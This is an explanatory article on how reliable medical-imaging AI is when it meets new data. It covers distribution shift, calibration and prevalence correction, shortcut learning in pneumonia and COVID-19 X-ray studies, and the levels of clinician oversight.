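# Reliability of AI on new data and human oversight in safety-critical uses such as medical imaging

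## What a diagnostic model learns and how it is tested

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to help read medical images, for example to find bleeding on a head scan or a suspicious spot on a mammogram. Developers train these models on past scans with known diagnoses. A model that does well on scans like those it was trained on can do worse at another hospital, on another scanner or a few years later. The cause is called distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Partly for this reason, hospitals generally keep a clinician in the process to catch the AI's mistakes. The safety of this arrangement depends on how often the model errs on new cases and how often the clinician notices. The same questions arise in other safety-critical uses, such as driving and aviation.

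### Devices in use and the people around them

Most regulated medical AI is for imaging. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, keeps a public list of those that use AI. In September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, 1,230 of them in radiology, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). The vendor IntuitionLabs notes that the latest decision on the list dates from 29 June. Radiology's share of the whole list has stayed at about three quarters. Pouyan Golshani and Mary Joseph found 1,094 radiology entries among the 1,430 authorisation records up to December 2025, according to an announcement by Golshani's software company, GigHz (2026).

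These numbers measure regulatory activity better than use. Each row is one authorisation, so a new version of an old product can get its own row, as Lee and Youn (2026) explain in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA staff find the devices mainly through AI-related terms in public summaries, and the list is not comprehensive, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page. An authorisation also does not mean that any hospital uses the device.

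The clinician's role varies widely. In the most familiar arrangement, the radiologist reads every scan and sees the AI's advice either from the start (concurrent reading) or only after forming a first opinion (second reading). The argument for using both the radiologist and the AI is that they make different mistakes. In Knowable Magazine, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz imagines a tool that finds 95% of lung nodules where radiologists find 90%, and points out that the radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the tool misses. The drawback is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against other evidence or to miss what it does not flag.

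In some setups, the radiologist reads only the images that the AI passes on. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* describes this approach for chest X-rays, most of which are normal. Software separates the normal images from the abnormal ones, and the radiologist concentrates on the abnormal ones. The images the software clears are read autonomously, meaning that the AI issues a result without a clinician looking at the case. Some triage software only moves urgent scans up the queue, so a radiologist still reads every scan.

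A radiologist can also check and approve reports drafted by AI instead of writing them. Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, is an obvious tool for drafting, but Mesko reports that as of September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses it. In the least direct form of oversight, a person monitors error rates, samples and alarms instead of seeing each case.

*Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* arranges such roles on a scale from level 0, where the radiologist works without AI, to level 4, where AI acts and no radiologist validates the result. In August 2026, the FDA published a similar, non-binding scale for comment, covering devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), it runs from software that only informs, through software that directs an action, to supervised and then fully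 autonomous action. Risk rises along that scale and with the harm a wrong output could do, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

The model's role also affects what a test result means. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement of five radiology societies, notes that the mode of use can change how researchers should analyse the performance of readers with AI. A test of the model alone does not measure how well a radiologist performs with it.

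### Training on labelled scans

Radiologists have had computer-aided detection for about thirty years. In the older programs, engineers specified which features to look for, such as the shape, size or texture of a lesion. Current systems use deep learning, which does not require engineers to specify these features. The most common form of deep learning in radiology is supervised learning, in which developers give the model scans, each paired with the answer it should produce.

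The model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. It takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs a score between 0 and 1. At the start, the scores are close to useless. For each batch of scans, the computer compares the scores with the labels and calculates a penalty, typically the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct answer. If the scan shows a tumour, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives a penalty of 2.30. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average penalty.

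This procedure adjusts the weights to detect whatever patterns in the pixels best reproduce the training labels. Nothing in it checks whether a pattern comes from disease, so a pattern produced by the scanner can lower the penalty just as much as one produced by a tumour.

The labels can be wrong too. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, recommend the term "reference standard" over the popular "ground truth" because the label on a medical image may be uncertain. It may come from a biopsy, a panel of experts or a phrase that software extracted from an old radiology report. A model trained on report phrases learns to predict what radiologists wrote, which can differ from what the patients had.

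### Internal and external tests

A large network can memorise its training scans, so a high score on them is weak evidence that it will work on new ones. Developers therefore split their data first, often into about 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. They use the tuning cases to compare candidate models and choose settings, and they keep the test cases until the end. When fifty candidates are compared on the same cases, the top score is partly due to luck, and testing the chosen model on unused cases removes that advantage.

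The parts of the dataset should also have no patients in common, as Tejani and colleagues advise. Two X-rays of one person show the same ribs, perhaps the same pacemaker, and often the same disease. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, a model can get the right answer by recognising the patient.

Researchers have often called such tests "validation", a word that in machine learning also means tuning. Tejani and colleagues discourage it for that reason and prefer "internal test" for a test on unseen data from the training sites and "external test" for a test on data from other sites.

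A test score can predict how a model will perform on next year's patients for the same reason that an opinion poll can predict a vote. Let P be the process that produces a hospital's cases, including who comes in, how the staff scan them and what diseases they have. The model has a true error rate on cases from P, which nobody can observe directly. If the test cases are a fresh random sample from P, the error rate on them is an unbiased estimate of the true one, and the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases. For example, if a model catches 180 of 200 ill patients, or 90%, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is roughly 86% to 94%.

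All of this holds only if later cases also come from P. If another hospital's cases come from a different process, Q, the model has a different error rate there, which the test did not measure. A larger test set from P does not help, because it only narrows the interval around the estimated error rate for P.

An external test uses data from other sites, so a good result is much better evidence than an internal test that the model does not depend on the peculiarities of the hospital where it was trained. But the test covers only particular sites in particular years, and another hospital may differ from both the training and test sites. Brady and colleagues therefore want users to check a tool's accuracy on their own target population before adopting it, and to monitor it afterwards. For models that are hard to inspect, they suggest a higher standard of evidence, including external or multi-centre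 data and prospective evaluation in a setting similar to where the tool will be used.

Much of the published evidence is weaker than that. In *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, 18 of the 21 studies were retrospective, meaning they used existing cases, and only one was a randomised trial. Authorisation does not necessarily add much evidence. In the count by Lee and Youn, 1,376 of 1,430 authorisations went through the FDA's 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, generally without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered prospective trial. Only three had an evaluation of outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

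Lunde's search could not include test data that companies filed with the FDA but never published, so the devices have probably been tested more than these figures suggest. However, the public summaries omit most of what an application may contain, so hospitals cannot easily judge those tests.

### Sensitivity, predictive value, AUC and calibration

Suppose a model reads the scans of 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are ill. The prevalence, the share of the population with the disease, is then 20%. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the results are as follows.

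| | AI flags the scan | AI clears the scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Healthy | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of ill patients the model flags, here 180 of 200. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, here 720 of 800. A doctor looking at a flagged scan needs the positive predictive value, which is the probability that a flagged patient is ill. Here it is 180 of 260, or 69%. The negative predictive value, the probability that a cleared patient is healthy, is 720 of 740, or 97%.

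Predictive values depend heavily on prevalence. A flag from this model multiplies the odds of disease by 9, which is the sensitivity divided by one minus the specificity (0.9 / 0.1). *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification* gives a reported prevalence of abnormalities in chest X-rays of 1% to 20%. At 20%, a flag raises the odds from 1:4 to 9:4. At 1%, it raises them only from 1:99 to 9:99. Of 1,000 patients at 1% prevalence, the model would flag 9 of the 10 who are ill and 99 of the 990 who are healthy, so the positive predictive value would be 8%. It is lower than at 20% because more of the patients are healthy and there are more false alarms, even though the model's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

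The negative predictive value rises as prevalence falls, which can make a model look better than it is. At 1% prevalence the value is 99.9%, but a program that cleared every scan unread would reach 99%.

Both 90% figures also apply to a single decision threshold, the score above which the software flags a scan. Lowering the threshold flags more people who have the disease, but also more who don't, and raising it does the reverse. Developers often summarise performance across all thresholds with the AUC, the area under the curve that plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate. It equals the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

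Suppose three ill patients have scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two healthy ones have 0.6 and 0.2. The ill patient has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one ill and one healthy patient (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. A change of scanner might, in a crude case, halve every score. The order would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.83. But with a threshold of 0.5, the software, which flagged two of the three ill patients before, would now flag nobody. A hospital could therefore see a reassuring AUC in an external test even though the device misses every case at its factory setting.

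The halved scores have lost their calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the patients to whom a calibrated model gives a 30% chance of disease, about 30% have it. Calibration also depends on prevalence. If a model correctly gives a patient a 50% chance of disease in a clinic where one patient in five is ill, the same scan would indicate a chance of about 4% in a population where one in a hundred is ill, even if the disease looks identical in both places. Unless somebody adjusts the model, it will still report 50%.

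### Robustness and reliability

Engineers distinguish robustness from reliability. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes its definitions of both from an international standard. Robustness is the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Reliability is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. No diagnostic model works without failure, so for medical AI reliability has to mean that the system does its job at a known failure rate over time. Scans deliberately manipulated to fool a model are a different problem, which NIST treats mainly under security.

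A model can have either property without the other. One that finds 70% of tumours at every hospital and on every scanner is robust, but it may still miss too many to be usable. If a clinic never changes its equipment, a model that finds 95% of tumours there for five years is reliable in that clinic, even if it would fail at another hospital. Most clinics replace their scanners, and their patients change too, so a model usually needs some robustness to stay reliable over time, or someone who notices when its failure rate changes.

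## How data at a new site differs from the training data

Distribution shift can come from different scanners, different patients or different ways of recording diagnoses. Each needs a different remedy, and a correction for one can make another worse.

### Which part of the distribution changes

Let x stand for an image and y for its label, such as "ill" or "healthy". The training data come from a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of each combination of image and label. It can be split in two ways:

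p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first version, p(x) is how common each kind of image is, and p(y|x) is the probability of disease given the image, which is what a diagnostic model estimates. In the second, p(y) is the prevalence of the disease, and p(x|y) describes what images of ill and healthy patients look like.

Under covariate shift, p(x) changes and p(y|x) stays the same. A clinic might start to see more elderly patients, for instance, but a given scan still indicates the same probability of disease. Under prevalence shift, which machine-learning papers usually call label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) stays the same. More people may have the disease, but it looks the same on a scan. Under concept shift, p(y|x) changes. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu et al., 2026) lists new diagnostic criteria and outcome definitions as causes of concept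 shift.

Prevalence shift also changes p(y|x), but in a way that Bayes' rule predicts. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate this with coughing. A cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but much stronger evidence during an epidemic, even though pneumonia causes the same cough as before. Someone who assumed covariate shift would keep using the old probability and underestimate the risk.

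### Kinds of shift in medical imaging

These definitions do not separate a change in the patients from a change in the scanner. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) therefore adds a third variable, z, for the patient's real anatomy, which the image shows imperfectly, and distinguishes five kinds of shift.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Population | p(z), the range of anatomy | A model trained on younger men's prostates meets older men's, which differ in size and appearance |
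| Prevalence | p(y), the share of patients who are ill | A model trained in a specialist clinic moves to general screening |
| Manifestation | p(z\|y), how the disease shows in the body | Tumours at the new site are at an earlier stage |
| Acquisition | p(x\|z), how equipment turns anatomy into an image | A hospital uses a weaker MRI magnet, or a laboratory stains tissue slides differently |
| Annotation | p(y\|x), how people label a given image | Two centres use different grading scales for the same lesion |

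Abdelsamea and colleagues classify scanner differences as covariate shift, which is correct only if a given image indicates the same diagnosis on both the old and new scanners. This may not be true if the new scanner produces grainier images, because a texture that indicated lung disease on the old scanner could be normal on the new one.

Data at a new site usually differs from the training data in several ways at once. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, took a model trained at Duke University and tested it on mammograms from Emory University and the company iCAD. GE machines produced about 80% of the Duke test images, while all the Emory images came from Hologic machines. The Emory patients were younger. Cancer was present in 46% of the Duke test images, 26% of the Emory images and 447 of the 449 iCAD masses.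 One radiologist labelled all the Duke data, but several labelled the data from the other two sources.

The model first classifies the edge of a mass, which is a matter of judgement, and then predicts whether the mass is malignant, which a biopsy can settle. From Duke to Emory, the AUC for edges fell from 0.95 to 0.63. The AUC for malignancy fell from 0.84 to 0.74, with overlapping confidence intervals. Because edge labels depend on judgement, their larger drop suggests that annotation shift was a major cause, as Moffett and colleagues think likely. But the sites also differed in other ways, and there were only 103 Emory images, so the study cannot show how much each shift contributed.

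Some shifts come from how patients reach a hospital. Bai, Su and Nie (2026) point out in *CIV-DG* that doctors tend to send complex and rare cases to specialist centres. The hospital then becomes a clue to the diagnosis. Developers cause other shifts when they assemble the data. If they throw out blurred scans, the model will receive worse images in use than in training. If they include equal numbers of ill and healthy patients, the training data will have a disease prevalence of 50%, which few clinics have.

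### Whether the disease causes the image

Choosing a correction requires knowing which factor stayed the same. Castro and colleagues argue that this depends on the direction of cause and effect between image and label. To find the direction, they ask whether the label could have been different if someone had digitally edited the image beforehand. Editing a photograph of a mole would not change the result of a biopsy, so the disease causes the image. Editing the photograph could change a dermatologist's rating of it as "benign" or "suspicious", so the image causes that label. The image also causes the label when the label is a tumour outline that a radiologist draws on a scan.

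The argument rests on the principle that how often a cause occurs gives no information about how it produces its effect. When the disease causes the image, p(y) can change while p(x|y) stays the same, because melanoma can become more common without looking any different. When the image causes the label, p(x) can change while p(y|x) stays the same, because a clinic can receive a different mix of moles without any change in how dermatologists would rate a particular photograph.

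Suppose a model gives a photograph of a mole a score of 50% at a clinic where 20% of moles have the label it predicts, and is then used at a clinic where 1% do. If the label is melanoma confirmed by biopsy, the correct probability for the same photograph at the new clinic is about 4%. If the label is a dermatologist's opinion that the mole is "suspicious", half of dermatologists would still call this photograph suspicious, so 50% remains correct and lowering the score to 4% would introduce an error.

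Human raters are probably less consistent than this assumes. Lipton and colleagues mention research in which people classified items differently depending on what else they were shown. The causal direction can also be unclear. A label extracted from a radiology report seems to describe the image, but the radiologist may also have relied on a blood test. Castro and colleagues accept that such cases may have no single correct answer, and ask developers to state which direction they assume.

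### Correcting for a different prevalence

Lowering the prevalence from 20% to 1% cut the example model's positive predictive value from 69% to 8%, with sensitivity and specificity both still at 90%. When the disease causes the image, the same reasoning gives a correction for each patient's probability. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule is:

odds of disease given x = [p(x|ill) / p(x|healthy)] × prior odds

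The prior odds are the prevalence divided by one minus the prevalence. The ratio in brackets depends only on p(x|y), so it is the same at both sites, and only the prior odds need replacing:

new odds = old odds × (prior odds at the new site / prior odds in the training data)

A model output of 50% means odds of 1. The prior odds are 1/4 at the training prevalence of 20% and 1/99 at the new site's prevalence of 1%, so the corrected odds are 1 × (1/99) / (1/4) = 4/99, or 0.040. The corrected probability is 0.040 / 1.040, or about 4%. The model would have to output 96% for the corrected probability to be 50%.

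The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so the order of the patients and the AUC do not change. However, the hospital has to change the threshold if it wants to act at the same level of risk.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested this kind of correction on 30 medical image tasks. They trained a network for each task and drew test sets in which the largest class was between one and ten times as common as the smallest. The further these proportions were from those in the development data, the worse the calibration became. Temperature scaling, the most popular remedy, did not solve the problem. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant, which makes all the probabilities more or less extreme but cannot move them towards a particular class.

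Adding a separate constant for each class, fitted using the expected prevalence, kept the calibration error close to zero and reduced the average penalty for wrong decisions by 25% compared with no recalibration. Small errors in the estimated prevalence did little harm. Yet of 53 papers that had used the same datasets, only one explicitly mentioned recalibration.

Godau and colleagues created the shift by resampling, which kept p(x|y) the same, as the correction assumes. Their experiment is good evidence that the correction works when this assumption is true, but it does not show how often that is the case between real hospitals. There is a little evidence from separate patient groups. In *RCAF for patient-level thyroid ultrasound malignancy prediction under leakage-free evaluation and calibration*, 73.9% of the development cases were benign, compared with 52.2% of the test cases, and correcting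 for the difference reduced the calibration error.

In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) applied a publicly released model to electrocardiograms from 45,878 patients at another hospital. For aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, the model's average predicted probability was 40%, but only 5.1% of the patients had the condition. The model also overestimated on its developers' own test data, so the move to a new hospital did not cause the overestimation.

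The researchers used the odds formula to adjust the model's predictions from an assumed prevalence of 50% to the prevalence in the developers' training data. At the new hospital, this shrank the gap for aortic stenosis from 35.4 percentage points to 0.5 without using any local diagnoses. Recalibration with local diagnoses did better where local prevalence differed most from the training prevalence, most notably for fluid around the heart.

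### When sensitivity and specificity change too

The odds formula requires patients with the disease at the new site to look like those with the disease in the training data, and the same for patients without it. In practice, when prevalence changes, these groups often change too. At a specialist hospital, patients with the disease tend to be at a more advanced stage, which is easier to see, and patients without it often have another illness that resembles it.

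*The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, an analysis of 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests, found that sensitivity tended to be higher and specificity lower where prevalence was higher. The studies covered medical tests in general, so the effect may differ in size for imaging AI.

Suppose at 1% prevalence the example model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80% and its specificity rises from 90% to 95%. Its positive predictive value is then 14%, higher than the 8% that the simple calculation gives, but it misses two in ten ill patients instead of one in ten. A hospital that adjusted only for prevalence would overestimate false alarms and underestimate missed cases.

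### Estimating the new prevalence

A hospital can take the new prevalence from medical records or from epidemiological studies. If neither is available, it can estimate the figure from the model's own output on unlabelled scans, using the method of Lipton and colleagues. Call the unknown prevalence π. A model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags this share of scans:

share flagged = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π

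If the model flags 10.8% of scans, π is 1%. The method works even for an inaccurate model, as long as the model flags ill patients at a different rate from healthy ones, p(x|y) has not changed, and the training data included every class.

The estimate needs many scans when the disease is rare. With 1,000 scans, its standard error in this example is about 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than the prevalence. With 100,000 scans, it is about 0.12 points.

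*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) covers another method, introduced by Saerens and colleagues, which uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions. The method starts with a guess at the prevalence and uses the odds formula to correct every patient's probability. The average of the corrected probabilities becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the estimate barely changes. This method treats the model's outputs as true probabilities, so poor calibration can distort the result.

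### Changes over time

Data can also shift at the hospital where a model was trained. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026), a review of why good test results often fail to carry over into practice, lists several causes of this drift, including replacement scanners, software updates, new imaging protocols, new treatments and changes in the patient population. A new scanner causes acquisition shift, while a new treatment can cause manifestation shift because a treated tumour may look different from an untreated one.

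A new disease definition causes concept shift. In the study by Otabor and colleagues, one of the conditions was a heart wall at least 1.3 cm thick. If doctors raised the minimum to 1.5 cm, a patient with a 1.4 cm wall would be reclassified from ill to healthy, even though their heart and electrocardiogram had not changed. The model would keep applying the old definition until someone retrained or adjusted it.

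A new disease is harder still, because the model has no label for it. A chest X-ray model trained before 2020 could only assign COVID-19 patients to one of the categories it already had. The odds formula can't correct for this, because it would divide by the prevalence of COVID-19 in the training data, which was zero. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) states that proper reasoning about a class missing from the training data is not possible.

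### Feedback from the model's own use

Using a model can change the data a hospital records afterwards. Castro and colleagues point out that patients have a skin biopsy only if the examination raises suspicion, so biopsied moles do not represent moles in general. When AI helps to decide who has a biopsy, its mistakes affect which cases get confirmed labels.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer, and biopsies only the 260 that the model flags. The biopsies confirm 180 cancers. The hospital records the 20 patients whose cancers the model missed as healthy, at least until they develop symptoms. Because the model flagged every recorded cancer, anyone who checked it against those records would calculate its sensitivity as 100% instead of 90%. A new model trained on the same records would learn to classify cancers like the 20 missed ones as healthy.

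The hospital could avoid the false labels by training only on patients who had a biopsy. If those patients were chosen from the image alone, p(y|x) among them would still be correct, as Castro and colleagues explain. But the new model's training data would include none of the cancers that the old model missed. Prevalence in that data would also be 69%, since 180 of the 260 patients were ill. If doctors chose patients partly on symptoms, the selection could also create associations between image and disease that do not exist among patients in general. Fully examining a random sample of the cleared patients would reveal some of the missed cancers and show how common they are.

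Using an AI can change the labels even when every patient gets one. A radiologist who sees the AI's advice while writing a report may repeat its mistakes, and a model trained on that report would then learn them. When software correctly warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, early treatment may prevent the illness, and the warning would then look like a false alarm in the record.

### Which shifts can be corrected without new labels

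Prevalence shift is the easiest kind of shift to correct. To correct it, a hospital needs a calibrated model and both the old and new prevalence, and the distribution of images within each diagnosis, p(x|y), must not have changed.

Population shift may need no correction if p(y|x) is the same at both sites and the training data included similar patients. A model that is too simple to fit all patients well can benefit from reweighting, in which developers retrain it with more weight on the training images that resemble those at the new site. Reweighting requires images from the new site but not their diagnoses. It doesn't guarantee good performance on kinds of patient missing from the training data.

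Developers can partly correct acquisition shift by converting images to a common resolution and brightness range, or by training the model to ignore differences between scanners. These methods can go wrong if the prevalence has also changed. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* describes a method that needs no labels from the new site, but it assumes that the prevalence is roughly the same there or that the hospital knows the new figure. The paper advises against using it without further investigation when too little is known about the cause of the shift.

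Castro and colleagues see no general solution to annotation shift or manifestation shift without strong assumptions about what has changed. People may have to relabel some of the data to deal with annotation shift, and handling a new disease requires labelled examples of it.

A hospital often does not know which shift it has, and it cannot tell from the share of scans flagged, because a rise in prevalence and a new scanner can increase that share by the same amount. The example model flags 10.8% of scans at 1% prevalence. If a new scanner raised the model's false-positive rate from 10% to 12%, the model would flag 12.8%, and the method of Lipton and colleagues would put the prevalence at 3.5% when it was still 1%. The hospital would then raise every patient's probability of disease when it should be dealing with the scanner.

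*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes the use of AI at two breast screening services. In roughly the first two weeks, the AI recalled 11.3% of cases for further tests at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After the researchers adjusted the threshold, the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AUC in use was 0.98, the same as in the earlier retrospective study, so the model still ranked cases well. But bringing the recall rate close to its target doesn't show how many cancers the new threshold misses.

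*Assessing generalizability of a dengue classifier across multiple datasets* explains that correcting predictions is generally impossible without assumptions about how the data changed. Checking those assumptions requires diagnoses from the new site. Godau and colleagues, whose method needs no new labels, still consider a test on data from the new site indispensable. That test requires a large sample when the disease is rare. At 1% prevalence, a hospital would need a random sample of about 20,000 patients to find 200 who are ill.

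## Why models rely on features that fail elsewhere

Moving to a new hospital or scanner harms a model's performance most when the model relies on something other than signs of the disease. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. One example is the metal letter that technicians place beside a patient to mark left or right on an X-ray. The letter's appearance varies between hospitals. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace many failures of deep learning to shortcuts and point to related problems in animal psychology and education.

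### Why training rewards shortcuts

A model can lower its training penalty by using any feature that helps predict the labels, including which hospital an X-ray comes from. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The pneumonia rate was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, which supplied 73% of the images.

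A model that gives every patient the overall rate of 10.3% has an average penalty of 0.33. A model that recognises only the hospital, and outputs 34.2% or 1.2% accordingly, has an average penalty of 0.22, which is a third lower even though the model has learned nothing about lungs.

X-rays often don't show clearly whether a patient has pneumonia. Even after a model has learned what the disease looks like, it can therefore lower its training loss by also recognising which hospital a scan came from, if pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than others. An internal test doesn't expose this shortcut, because it uses scans from the same hospitals, where the shortcut still works.

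### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 X-rays in all: 112,120 from NIH, 42,396 from Mount Sinai and 3,807 from Indiana University's network, where 1.0% showed pneumonia. They trained the same kind of network on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data and on both, and kept the Indiana X-rays for external tests. These were the AUCs for pneumonia:

| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana test |
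|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Each model trained on data from one hospital did significantly worse at the other hospital, but not significantly worse at Indiana. The model trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled internal test and 0.815 at Indiana.

Much of the model's AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test came from telling the two hospitals apart. On X-rays from either hospital alone, it did about as well as a model trained only there. When the researchers ignored the images and simply ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, the AUC on the pooled test was 0.861. This ranking works because about 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai and about 80% of the other X-rays came from NIH. In about 73% of random pairs of one patient with pneumonia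 and one without, the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so the ranking is right. In another 25%, both are from the same hospital, which counts as half right and brings the total to about 0.86.

The pooled model still had a higher AUC at Indiana than either single-hospital model, so combining the data probably did no harm there. But the internal test made the model look much better than it was. The size of the gap is uncertain because only 39 Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, and the 95% confidence interval for the model's AUC of 0.815 there runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

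A separate network, trained to name the hospital, was right for 99.95% of X-rays from NIH, 99.98% from Mount Sinai and 95.6% from Indiana. The metal letters helped, but cropping them out would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 73% of the regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. Differences in image processing or compression may explain this.

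Shortcuts can exist within one hospital too. Another network correctly identified whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was more common in the ward X-rays (41.1%) than in the emergency ones (32.8%). The researchers discovered only by going through the images by hand that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed.

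### An experiment that varied only the prevalence

A model can identify the hospital, but the pneumonia model may not have done so. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues built five datasets, each with 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. Every dataset had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, with the same rate for men and women. Only the rates at the two hospitals varied between datasets.

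| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC, internal test | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, and the model did almost equally well internally and at Indiana. As the rates moved apart, the internal AUC rose. The scanners, number of images and training method stayed the same, so the rise must have come from the link between hospital and disease. The experiment also counts against the simpler explanation that models do worse at Indiana because its images look different from the training images. They were just as different for the model trained with equal rates, which did almost as well at Indiana as it did internally.

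The evidence is weaker that shortcuts also made the models worse at Indiana, rather than only inflating the internal scores. The estimates there fall steadily, but the confidence intervals of the best and worst overlap. The training examples also became less varied, since 990 of the 1,000 pneumonia cases in the most unequal datasets came from one hospital.

### COVID-19 X-rays

Early in the pandemic, many developers took X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. Any difference between the sources then perfectly predicted whether a patient had COVID-19. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 NIH X-rays without COVID-19. Models trained on these images lost half of their predictive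 performance on X-rays from Spain.

The researchers tested other explanations for the loss in performance. Simpler models, which might be less prone to learning shortcuts, lost performance too. Images in publications may also show unusually clear cases, so the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, but performance still fell.

They then replaced the left-right marker on one X-ray with a marker typical of the COVID-19 source, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose. The reverse swap lowered the odds. Swapping random patches of the same size had significantly less effect. This is stronger evidence than a heat map of the regions that influenced the model, because it shows that changing the marker changes the output.

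Some shortcuts, such as differences in contrast or sharpness, have no location that a heat map could highlight. To detect them, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random and altered the contrast or sharpness of one half. They then trained a network to tell the halves apart. Because all the X-rays were normal, the network could not learn anything about disease. If it could also separate COVID-19 patients from others in another dataset, that dataset had to contain the same shortcut.

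On COVIDx, a popular public dataset, these networks had AUCs of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three datasets curated by medical professionals, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. Zhang and colleagues also trained two COVID-19 models. The one trained on COVIDx had an internal AUC of 1.00 and external AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61. The other, trained on patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals and months, had an internal AUC of 0.78 and external AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79. A buyer who compared internal scores would have chosen the model that did worse on external data. COVIDx may contain other shortcuts, so contrast and sharpness may not explain the whole drop in performance.

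### Shortcuts that an external test misses

An external test reveals a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new site. Hospitals often X-ray very ill patients in bed, with the beam passing from front to back, while for patients who can stand it usually passes from back to front. A model that recognised the beam's direction could therefore do well at both the original and new sites without detecting the disease. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify beam direction and the patient's sex in both the training and external data. Both datasets also contained a difference in how patients were positioned. The researchers inferred, but did not measure, that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their models' performance.

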